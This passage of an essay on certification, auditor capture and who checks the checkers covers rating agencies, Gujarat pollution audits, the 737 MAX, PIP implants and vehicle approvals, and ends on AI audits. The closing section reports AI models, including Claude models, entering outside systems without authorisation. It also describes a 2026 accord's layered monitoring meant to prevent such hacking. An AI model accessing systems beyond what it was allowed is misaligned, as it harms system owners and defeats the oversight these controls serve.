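### Whether reputation keeps certifiers honest

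Executives of rating agencies often answer such criticism by saying that their agencies would lose their reputation if they misled people. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) works out when the risk of losing its reputation is enough to keep a certifier from being captured, which means serving the party it examines instead of those who rely on its verdict.

In his model, a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The certifier can examine the product honestly for a fee p, at a cost c to itself, or it can take a bribe and certify the product as perfect. Buyers learn the true quality once they have used the product. If the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again. The certifier stays honest if

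λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The left side is the value to the certifier of the most tempting bribe. A producer with a poor product would pay up to 1 − p, and λ is the fraction of this that the certifier can use, since a disguised payment such as a consulting contract is worth less to it than cash. The right side is the future profit the certifier would lose. A share 1 − 2p of producers buy honest certificates, each bringing a profit of p − c, and δ is the value the certifier puts on a pound next period relative to a pound now.

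Suppose examinations cost nothing, the fee is 0.25 and the bribe is paid in cash. The bribe is worth 0.75, while honest work earns an average of 0.125 per period, a sixth as much. The certifier stays honest only if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.857. If two certifiers share the market equally, each has half as much future profit to protect, and δ must be at least 0.923. Strausz concludes that high fees and a single certifier make honest certification easier to sustain, and that price competition tends to produce a monopoly.

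He also suggests that the American law that separated auditing from consulting after Enron's collapse could make auditors easier to capture, because they would have less income to lose if caught. That may be true of some firms, but the consulting fees Enron paid Andersen also gave Andersen a reason to keep its client happy.

The assumption that buyers quickly learn the truth is doubtful for driverless cars. If δ is 0.95, the future profits in the example are worth about 2.4, more than three times the bribe. But taking the bribe would still be profitable if the chance of a false pass being discovered were below about 32%. A fleet with twice the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report would drive about 46 million miles on average before its first death, and one death would not prove that the certificate was false. Reputation should therefore protect passengers better against frequent,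 visible faults than against rare, fatal ones.

Big testing companies have an extra reason to judge autonomous systems accurately, because a scandal over driverless cars could also lose them business checking simpler products such as lifts and kettles. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which reputation keeps rating agencies honest only if a large part of their income comes from rating simple products. But this incentive may be weaker than it seems, since customers who need a lift certificate may not care much about a mistake in another department.

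### Accurate certificates that reveal little

A certifier can leave the public badly informed even if every product it passes meets its stated standard. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay exactly what they expect a product to be worth. Suppose also that examinations cost nothing and the certifier charges everyone the same fee.

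If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 0.25. Sellers whose products have quality above 0.5 then apply, and the rest sell uncertified products for 0.25, their average quality. Half the sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller.

Suppose the certifier instead gives every applicant the same certificate. If buyers assume that any product without one is worthless, even the worst seller wants one. Certified products then sell for 0.5, the average quality of all products, and the certifier can charge almost that much for a certificate. It earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better.

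The result assumes that the certifier has no rivals, keeps to its announced rule and refuses bribes, and that buyers assume the worst of any seller without a certificate. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. This is more optimistic than the result of Bolton and colleagues, whose model lets sellers hide ratings they dislike. The result also assumes that quality is fixed in advance. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and Honest Certification*, point out that if sellers can improve their products, certificates have to reveal something to give sellers a reason to improve them.

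How certifiers charge can also affect their verdicts. After the financial crisis, regulators proposed flat, upfront fees so that rating agencies would not earn more for better ratings. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a monopoly certifier limited to flat fees can earn just as much as before by making its certificates vaguer. Flat fees may therefore remove a reason to inflate verdicts but give certifiers a reason to make them less informative.

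*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that pass-fail grading can inform the public better than exact grading when applying for a certificate is costly and voluntary. A mediocre company will not pay to have its exact score published, but it may apply for a pass. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4, only the top fifth of companies apply for an exact score, whereas the top half apply for a pass. In this example, pass-fail grading roughly halves the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality.

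This defence seems weak for robotaxis. Examinations cost little compared with building a driverless fleet, and governments can make them compulsory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels used fine-grained grades, but all 5 compulsory ones did.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Models can show that payment by the examined party might corrupt verdicts, but finding out how much it does requires repeating the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a check in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

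The system already had safeguards that looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors had evidently reported measurements they never took.

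The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years. Under it, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

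Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows follow from the researchers' estimates, and the last two are rough calculations that assume auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, their passes were even less reliable than the table shows.

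| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 61% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a passed reading was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

The hypothetical certifiers who passed 60% and 10% of unsafe systems are therefore plausible. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the change.

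Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

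The experiment is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work, but the size of the effect may not carry over to driverless cars. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a day and compare it with a legal limit. There is no similar reading for whether a safety case is convincing, so an auditor of driverless cars can be lenient by accepting a weak argument, without inventing any numbers. A second auditor would find that harder to prove than a made-up reading.

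### Factory auditors and privacy seals

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, or when everyone on the team was a man.

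The study had no repeat inspections to compare with the reports, so some of the differences may reflect real differences between factories or improvements at a factory between visits. But the results for training suggest that auditors can miss problems through lack of skill as well as lack of independence. That is a serious concern for driverless cars, because most of the people who best understand the driving software work for the companies that make it. The finding about returning auditors also fits the worry that assessors who work with a developer for years lose their independence.

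Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compares websites that paid TRUSTe for a privacy seal with other sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites for junk mail, spyware and other dangers. Edelman sat on its advisory board. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Visitors should therefore have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

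He attributes this to lax standards that attracted the wrong applicants. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change its practices. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed mildly informative, so the problem was not inherent in privacy seals.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that the rest all had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. This last point has some merit, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But a visitor who saw the seal would probably not have known that, so the seal could mislead her even if TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

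TRUSTe had promised to re-examine certified companies every year, but between 2006 and 2013 it failed to do so more than 1,000 times, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000 and said it had carried out most of its reviews.

Certifiers of driverless cars are unlikely to get such bad applicants, because building a driverless car takes years and a lot of money. They are more likely to miss re-examinations, which would be more serious for cars than for websites because a car's software changes much more often than a privacy policy.

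### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Employees paid by Boeing helped decide whether the company's 737 MAX met the FAA's rules. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor set off a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could originally move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing increased this to as much as 2.5 degrees after test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

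A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The House transportation committee's 2020 report added evidence of pressure inside the company. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

In its defence, Boeing said it had followed the FAA's normal process and had assumed, as the industry usually did, that trained pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The FAA's acting head defended delegation, telling Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That cost is a real obstacle, but it does not explain why engineers still responsible for the assessment had outdated information about a critical program.

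In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022 after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change to MCAS. Both outcomes are consistent with information about a dangerous change not reaching everyone who needed it.

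The case applies well to driverless cars, whose makers also change software after tests. An authority that relies on the maker's safety case can easily end up assessing an earlier or simpler version than the one on the road. A new vehicle authority with a small staff might do worse than the FAA, which had decades of experience and detailed rules.

Some differences favour the cars. A company can take a robotaxi fleet off the road within minutes, and a stopped car is usually safer than a plane whose pilots are fighting its controls. Many driving faults would also cause minor collisions before they killed anyone. But American passengers have less protection in that manufacturers certify their own cars without even a limited government review beforehand.

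### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo, is a separate company.

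TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 without finding the fraud. The company usually knew when the inspectors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. One patient later argued that the records would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

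A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and that its own task was to assess PIP's quality system and documents, not the implants.

The European Court of Justice largely accepted this account of the task in 2017. It held that a certifier had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

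National courts reached different conclusions about whether certifiers are liable to patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, but held in 2020 that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, but another appeal court, in Paris, found the company negligent in 2021.

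A robotaxi company would find this kind of fraud harder to hide in some ways, because its cars drive in public and their crashes leave records. But software is even less visible than silicone, so the company could more easily swap the tested version for another.

Narrow scope is the more general danger, because an audit can mislead people even when there is no fraud. TÜV Rheinland's approval of a quality system looked to patients like approval of the implants, and passengers could misread an audit of safety procedures in the same way. The European court's rule also gave certifiers an incentive to examine fewer records, because finding evidence of a problem obliged them to investigate further.

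## Who checks the checkers

A passenger who has learned how certifiers go wrong will want someone to check them. An accreditor can do that, but if she trusts the car because of the certifier, and the certifier because of the accreditor, she still needs a reason to trust the accreditor. Another body could vouch for the accreditor, but then she would need a reason to trust that body.

In practice, every chain of checkers either loops back on itself, as when accreditors vouch for one another, or ends at a body that nobody checks. Either way, passengers need a reason for trust that does not depend on another checker's word, such as a public record of past verdicts or a penalty for wrong ones.

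Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, calls "who shall guard the guardians?" the central question for public choice theory, which studies politics on the assumption that officials look after their own interests. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's advice that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. Anyone who follows this advice cannot rely on the good character of the last checker in the chain, and must give even a selfish one a reason to do the job well.

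### The guardians of trust

Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, treats trust as a relationship in which one person hands money, authority or responsibility to an agent, hoping for an uncertain return. People often control their agents through personal ties or contracts. A patient sees the same doctor for years, and a company writes penalties into its suppliers' contracts. Trust becomes impersonal when neither method works, because the agents are strangers and the person relying on them cannot specify, watch or judge what they do. The passenger is in this position with the certifier. She has never dealt with it, cannot evaluate its work and cannot undo a crash.

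People in the passenger's position rely on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, a mixture of procedural rules, entry requirements, inspectors and insurance-like schemes. These imitate what the passenger would do herself if she could. Procedural rules replace a contract, and selecting and policing agents replaces knowing them personally.

In Shapiro's view, rules about sampling, surprise visits or disclosure give outsiders conventions for interpreting what an agent reports, but do not produce objective truth. For example, if a passenger knows that auditors chose their sample of safety claims at random, she can learn more from a clean result than she could if the company had chosen the sample.

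The guardians are also agents whom the public cannot judge, so each new one brings new opportunities for abuse. Shapiro argues that people sometimes respond to a failure of trust by giving even more trust, which she compares to throwing good money after bad. Responses to later scandals fit this pattern. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. After the PIP scandal, the EU told certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act for it, although the FAA had failed to understand MCAS.

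The pattern does not prove that people wasted the extra trust. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully once someone other than the plants they audited hired and paid them, and engineers repeated some of their readings. Another layer of checking can be worthwhile if it changes what the existing auditors gain by lying.

### What another layer adds

In the earlier example, 80% of driverless systems are safe and the certifier passes 95% of those. It passes 10% of the unsafe ones if it is honest and 60% if it is captured. Suppose a passenger gives a 20% chance that it is captured. For her, the false-pass rate averages

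0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%,

and the chance that a certified system is safe is

0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 95%.

If an accreditor halves the chance of capture to 10%, the false-pass rate falls to 15%, and the chance that a certified system is safe rises to 0.76 ÷ 0.79, or about 96.2%.

The accreditor may be captured too. Suppose a sound accreditor reduces the certifier's chance of capture from 20% to 7.5%, while a captured one leaves it unchanged. If the accreditor's own chance of capture is 20%, the certifier's chance averages 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%, the figure used above. If another body checks the accreditor and halves the accreditor's chance of capture to 10%, the certifier's chance falls only to 0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 8.75%.

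| Checkers above the certifier | Chance that the certifier is captured | Chance that a certified system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 95.00% |
| An accreditor | 10% | 96.20% |
| An accreditor and a body that checks it | 8.75% | 96.36% |
| An endless chain | 8.57% | 96.38% |

A distant checker affects the passenger only through the bodies between them, and with these numbers each body passes on only an eighth of any improvement in the one above it. An endless chain would therefore add less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with a single accreditor, to the chance that a car that passes is safe. If the certifier instead examined cars more carefully and cut its honest mistakes from 10% to 5%, a car that passed would have a 97.3% chance of being safe with only one accreditor.

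The calculation also assumes that the certifier and accreditor are captured independently. But if both depend on fees from the same few robotaxi companies, whatever captures the certifier might also capture the accreditor. In that case, the accreditor works properly only when the certifier is already honest, and the chance of safety goes back to 95%.

Honest checkers can also miss the same faults. Suppose half of the unsafe systems have a fault that the accepted tests cannot reveal, perhaps because artificial rain does not affect the sensors as real rain does. An honest certifier would pass 95% of those, the same rate as for safe systems, and 10% of the other unsafe systems. Overall, it would pass 52.5% of unsafe systems, and a certified system would have only an 88% chance of being safe. An accreditor that checked whether the certifier had run the accepted tests correctly would find nothing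 wrong. A second checker is therefore most useful when it has a different source of funding and uses a different method from the first.

### Whether more checking brings more trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures, O'Neill (2002) doubts that the question of who guards the guardians has a complete answer. She argues that every guarantee is incomplete, and that people with a complete one would not need to trust anybody.

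British schools, hospitals and police forces had by then spent two decades under growing inspection, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called an "audit explosion". O'Neill observes that people reported more mistrust of institutions during the same years. She blames this partly on inspectors choosing indicators because they are easy to measure. A school has reason to pick an exam board with easier exams, even if the board's syllabus is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring less urgent procedures.

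Power adds that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the work itself, which gives the organisation a reason to put effort into looking auditable. A robotaxi company might therefore employ more people to tidy its safety case and fewer to look for flaws in it.

The evidence that audits failed to increase trust is weaker than the argument about incentives. O'Neill herself distrusts the polls, because people who tell pollsters they do not trust the water companies still drink tap water. If the polls cannot show that trust collapsed, they cannot show that audits failed to restore it either. Trust should also fall when inspectors find real faults, so a drop in trust may mean that it has become better calibrated.

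O'Neill wants "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence. She also argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check that source, and that publishing large amounts of information does not help them do this. An accreditor that followed her advice would spend less time on checklists and more time arguing with a certifier's engineers about a particular verdict.

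### Accreditation and peer evaluation

The standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011, provides for some of this. The accreditor reads a certifier's procedures and a selection of its files, visits its offices and watches its auditors work with a client. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the certifier, and for which kinds of work. Accreditation lasts at most five years, with no more than two years between visits. The accreditor can suspend or withdraw it, and may not sell certification or consultancy itself.

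An accreditor learns more from watching an audit than from reading its file, but the auditors know they are being watched. The accreditor also sees very few audits. If a certifier carries out 500 a year and the accreditor attends five, it sees 1% of them.

Accreditors check one another. They belong to international associations whose members accept each other's accreditations. To join and remain members, they must let a team from other members examine them, usually every four years. The evaluators know the work well, which few outsiders do. However, each accreditor will eventually be evaluated by the others, so it has a reason to be lenient. Its staff have also learned the same standards as the people they evaluate, and are likely to share their blind spots.

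Certifiers can also shop for a lenient accreditor. In the United States, several accreditors compete for certifiers' business. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, which is not allowed to seek profit or compete with those of other EU countries, so a certifier cannot look for a more lenient one in its own country.

### Inspecting and assigning auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected audit files to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the work, so an audit firm cannot threaten the board's income by taking its business elsewhere.

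Inspectors found that 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024 lacked enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. This suggests that large, licensed firms often sign opinions they have not fully supported, even when they know that someone may check their work. However, the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and insufficient evidence in an audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong.

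The board has itself failed to keep its inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the biggest audit firms, hired some of the board's former staff and obtained lists of the audits that inspectors were about to review, which let KPMG's employees improve the files beforehand. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. An inspector of robotaxi certifiers would face the same risk, because the few people who understand the work move between regulators, certifiers and developers.

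Malta gave the state a role at both the start and the end of its process for certifying AI systems. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme, which was voluntary unless another authority, such as the transport regulator, made it compulsory.

1. The applicant sends the Malta Digital Innovation Authority a "blueprint" that describes what the system does, how it works and where its limits are.
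2. The authority reviews the documents and investigates the applicant.
3. The applicant appoints an auditor from those the authority has approved, and the authority confirms that this auditor has the skills the job needs.
4. The auditor compares the software's code with the blueprint, examines how the organisation runs the system, and reports to the authority.
5. The authority decides whether to issue a certificate. Another audit follows every material change, and the certificate needs renewing every two years.

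Because the report goes to the authority, the applicant cannot hide an unfavorable one. If the certified system later behaves differently from the plain-English description in the blueprint, the description prevails in law, so users can hold the operator to it. But the applicant still picks the auditor, and can look for the most lenient one on the approved list. Ellul and colleagues, who include the authority's chairman and chief executive, give no measurements of how accurate the audits were.

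Random assignment would close that gap. Suppose one of five certifiers is captured and developers know which one. Every maker of an unsafe system goes to that certifier, so the false-pass rate is 60% and a certified system has an 86.4% chance of being safe. If a regulator instead assigns certifiers at random, which it can do without knowing which one is captured, unsafe systems reach the captured certifier only a fifth of the time. The false-pass rate falls to 20% and the chance of safety rises to 95%. That gain of more than eight percentage points is about seven times what the accreditor added in the earlier calculation.

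Assignment by lot requires several certifiers who can all do the work. If only one of the five understood systems that drive with a single AI model, drawing lots would usually send such a system to a certifier who did not. A regulator could draw from a shorter list for these cases, but developers would then have a better idea of which certifiers to try to win over.

### Liability, publication and insiders

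A certifier that has to pay injured people has a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects it. Suppose a lenient verdict on a self-driving car would bring a certifier £2 million in future fees. If the car then caused injuries that led to £30 million in claims, and there were a one in ten chance that courts would make the certifier pay, its expected loss would be £3 million, enough to deter it. But a certifier with assets of only £10 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss would be £1 million, less than the fees it would gain by being lenient.

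Compulsory insurance would make sure victims got their money. It would also bring in another checker, because an insurer that covers a certifier has to work out how often the certifier is wrong. This depends on courts being able to connect a crash to a careless examination years earlier, which the PIP patients had mixed success with. Certifiers may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by narrowing what they agree to examine.

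Publishing inspection reports lets customers and journalists apply pressure too, but O'Neill warns that people who know their words will become public tend to write bland reports. The American accounting board partly solves this by publishing the faults it finds in individual audits straight away, without naming the clients, but keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes them within a year. This lets inspectors be frank while still giving the firm a deadline. However, someone choosing an auditor learns of a serious weakness in a firm's controls only if the firm fails to fix it in time.

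Some false passes are known only to insiders. An engineer may know that the company reran a failed rain test until it passed, or a junior auditor may know that a manager removed a finding. When an insider's report of a serious vehicle safety violation leads to more than $1 million in penalties, American law lets NHTSA pay the insider 10% to 30% of them. In 2021 the agency awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported slow recalls of faulty engines. The law covers employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers, but it may not cover a certifier's staff, who would be best placed to report a captured certifier.

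### Choosing the easiest country

A government authority that grants approvals may, like a private certifier, be lenient or lack expertise. Under the revised UN agreement on vehicle approvals (United Nations, 2016), a country should grant approvals only if it has the technical competence. The article that contains this condition names no outside body to judge whether a country meets it. Each country also follows rules annexed to the agreement to assess and designate the technical services that run tests on its behalf.

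Government approval can itself depend on private certification. Before approving a vehicle, an authority must check that the factory can keep producing vehicles that match the approved type. It may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, as satisfying the initial part of that check. A passenger who trusts the government's approval is then partly relying on a commercial certifier and on whoever accredited it.

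Regulation No. 185 has its own provisions on the competence of authorities. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether they would also bind authorities that only receive approvals from abroad. According to UNECE, Britain's delegate replied that they would bind only the authority that grants the approval. Small countries therefore don't have to pay for experts in driving software, but without such experts they can't judge whether a foreign approval is sound.

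Countries that apply a UN regulation must recognise one another's approvals under it without asking for more tests or documents. A manufacturer with a weak system can therefore seek approval from the most lenient authority, just as it would look for the most lenient of several certifiers, and gain access to every other country that applies the regulation.

Clear numerical limits would leave less room for leniency. In an earlier discussion of vehicle cybersecurity, a European Commission expert pointed out that mutual recognition makes it important to define pass-fail criteria, even for audits (GlobalAutoRegs). Regulation No. 185 instead relies mainly on safety cases and management systems, which two competent authorities could judge differently. Authorities would have to assess virtual tests in much the same way, and delegates who met to discuss these tests in 2026 had still not settled what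 qualifications the authorities and technical services need (GlobalAutoRegs lists this as an outstanding issue).

Under the agreement, other countries can ask the approving authority for all the relevant information behind its decision. If they find that a vehicle breaks the technical requirements, the approving authority must get the fault corrected within three months, or normally six at most, or else withdraw the approval. Meanwhile, other countries may ban the vehicle from sale and use. These powers work well for a headlamp that is too dim, but another country would find it much harder to prove that a car falls short of a "competent and careful" driver when the approving authority has accepted the manufacturer's definition of one.

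Regulators can disagree about whether a product complies even when the limits are measurable. In 2016, for example, Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal software to weaken the emissions controls in some of its cars. Italy, which had approved the cars under the EU's system of mutual recognition, disagreed. The European Commission tried to mediate and then opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

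According to the Council of the EU, a 2013 assessment identified a need to harmonise how the EU's national authorities and technical services carried out approvals. EU law now provides for approval authorities to evaluate one another, and the Commission must publish summaries of the results. Publication makes these evaluations stronger than private peer reviews because a country's press and parliament can ask about a poor result.

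Two recent UN proposals would make it harder to exploit differences between authorities. One would require the same authority to certify a manufacturer's safety management system and approve its vehicles, so that no authority approves a car based on another authority's audit. Associations of carmakers and suppliers objected that a company dealing with several authorities would need two or three approvals of the same system, and that nobody had settled what happens to the other certificates if one authority challenges the one it issued (GlobalAutoRegs). That legal question needs an answer, but the repeated audits would also provide second opinions from authorities with different staff. Judging by the single-accreditor calculation, those second opinions seem worth paying for.

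The other proposal concerns automated lane keeping, a more limited technology. Before approving a system for use in several countries, an authority would have to give those countries' authorities at least 30 days' notice, and the manufacturer would summarise how it had assessed each country's traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that carmakers and suppliers oppose compulsory notice but would support sharing the documents during the approval process. Notice seems worth the delay because a country that knows its own roads may spot, for example, that the system misreads a local tram signal, and raising this before approval is easier than proving a violation afterwards.

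In October 2026 governments also began a series of UN workshops on applying the new driving rules uniformly. The TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and the international carmakers' association jointly serve as secretary. The role is administrative, but both groups have a commercial interest in how authorities interpret the rules. No group representing passengers or cyclists has a similar position.

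### Where the chain can stop

Mathematical proof can remove some of the need to trust the checkers, but not all of it. If a company can prove that its test results satisfy a rule, nobody has to take its word for the calculation, and in O'Neill's terms a proof makes trust unnecessary. But even with a zero-knowledge proof, someone still has to establish that the numbers came from real tests and that the rule is strict enough. The passenger also has to trust the specialists who tell her that the proof system is sound.

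The chain could instead stop at an authority that answers to elected politicians. If it approves dangerous cars, voters can punish the government that appointed its leaders. This leads back to the same passengers and pedestrians who could not judge the cars themselves, but they can notice a scandal without understanding sensors. The arrangement assumes that failures become public soon enough, which is doubtful for rare fatal faults, and that politicians do not put attracting the industry ahead of safety. Political control can also disrupt the work of a good inspector. The American accounting board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which forced out the board's chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time soon after a change of president.

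Hume's advice suggests setting selfish checkers against one another. Fettweis and colleagues describe a technical version that replaces a central database with a shared ledger, so users have to trust only that most of the ledger's operators are not malicious. Panels of certifiers could work similarly. If three certifiers examine the same car and each has an independent 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least two are captured is 10.4%. With five certifiers, the chance that a majority are captured is 5.8%, which is lower than the chance of capture with an endless chain of accreditors in the earlier example.

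Having several certifiers is a safeguard only if they are independent. Five certifiers with the same clients could all come to serve those clients' interests. Rivals also don't always gain by exposing each other. A robotaxi company that revealed a competitor's undeserved certificate might frighten passengers away from all robotaxis, and a certifier that exposed another might lose clients to a more discreet one. Rivalry is a more reliable check when the rivals want opposite outcomes, as an insurer and a manufacturer do when they argue over who should pay for a crash.

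In addition to the regulation of certifiers, Fettweis and colleagues count on the few people who can inspect a system themselves. The Volkswagen scandal is good evidence that this can work. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads, and the next year it reported that one Volkswagen had emitted up to about 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators had certified the car after laboratory tests. The team did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can obtain a diesel car and attach a measuring device to its exhaust pipe.

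Outsiders cannot buy a Waymo taxi and take it apart, and researchers could recheck Waymo's crash record only because the company publishes its mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs. Inspection by capable outsiders therefore depends on whether they have access and the time and money to use it. It also depends on whether the public can tell a careful critic from a careless one, which is difficult when even well-meant studies of robotaxi safety sometimes have to be retracted.

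A regulator could supply the access by picking 5% of certificates at random each year and giving the full safety case, test logs and verdict to engineers from universities or insurers. It could choose the engineers by lot and pay them from a levy on the industry. A certifier that had issued 20 false passes would then face a 64% chance that outsiders would re-examine at least one of them. The engineers would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but they should be free to publish whether they agreed with the verdict, and why.

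## Audits of AI models, AI agents, drones and ships

AI models are easier for outsiders to inspect than robotaxis, because anyone can open a chatbot and try to make it misbehave. They are harder to judge, though, because the same model may be writing software, advising a patient and handling a shop's complaints at the same time. A car has one job, and a crash is plainly a failure. Drones and ships are more like cars, and their regulators had decades of experience with pilots and crews before computers took over.

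| System | What examiners can measure | Who examines it | What access they get | Who reads the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Crashes per mile, behaviour in tests | Approval authorities and hired auditors | Safety case, test results, crash records | Regulators, and passengers in a much shorter form |
| Frontier AI model (one of the most capable) | Performance on tests for dangerous abilities | Mostly specialists chosen by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | The developer and its board, sometimes the public |
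| AI agent sold to businesses | Errors on set tasks, resistance to attacks | Accountants and security firms | The agent and the company's controls | Corporate customers and insurers |
| Drone | Losses of control per flight hour, number of people below | National aviation authorities and the EU's aviation agency | Design data, operating procedures, logs | The authority and the operator |
| Ship | Collisions, equipment faults | Classification societies and the country of registration | Plans, equipment, the ship itself | Ports, insurers and cargo owners |

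### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

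Hacking was a practical concern because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during tests.

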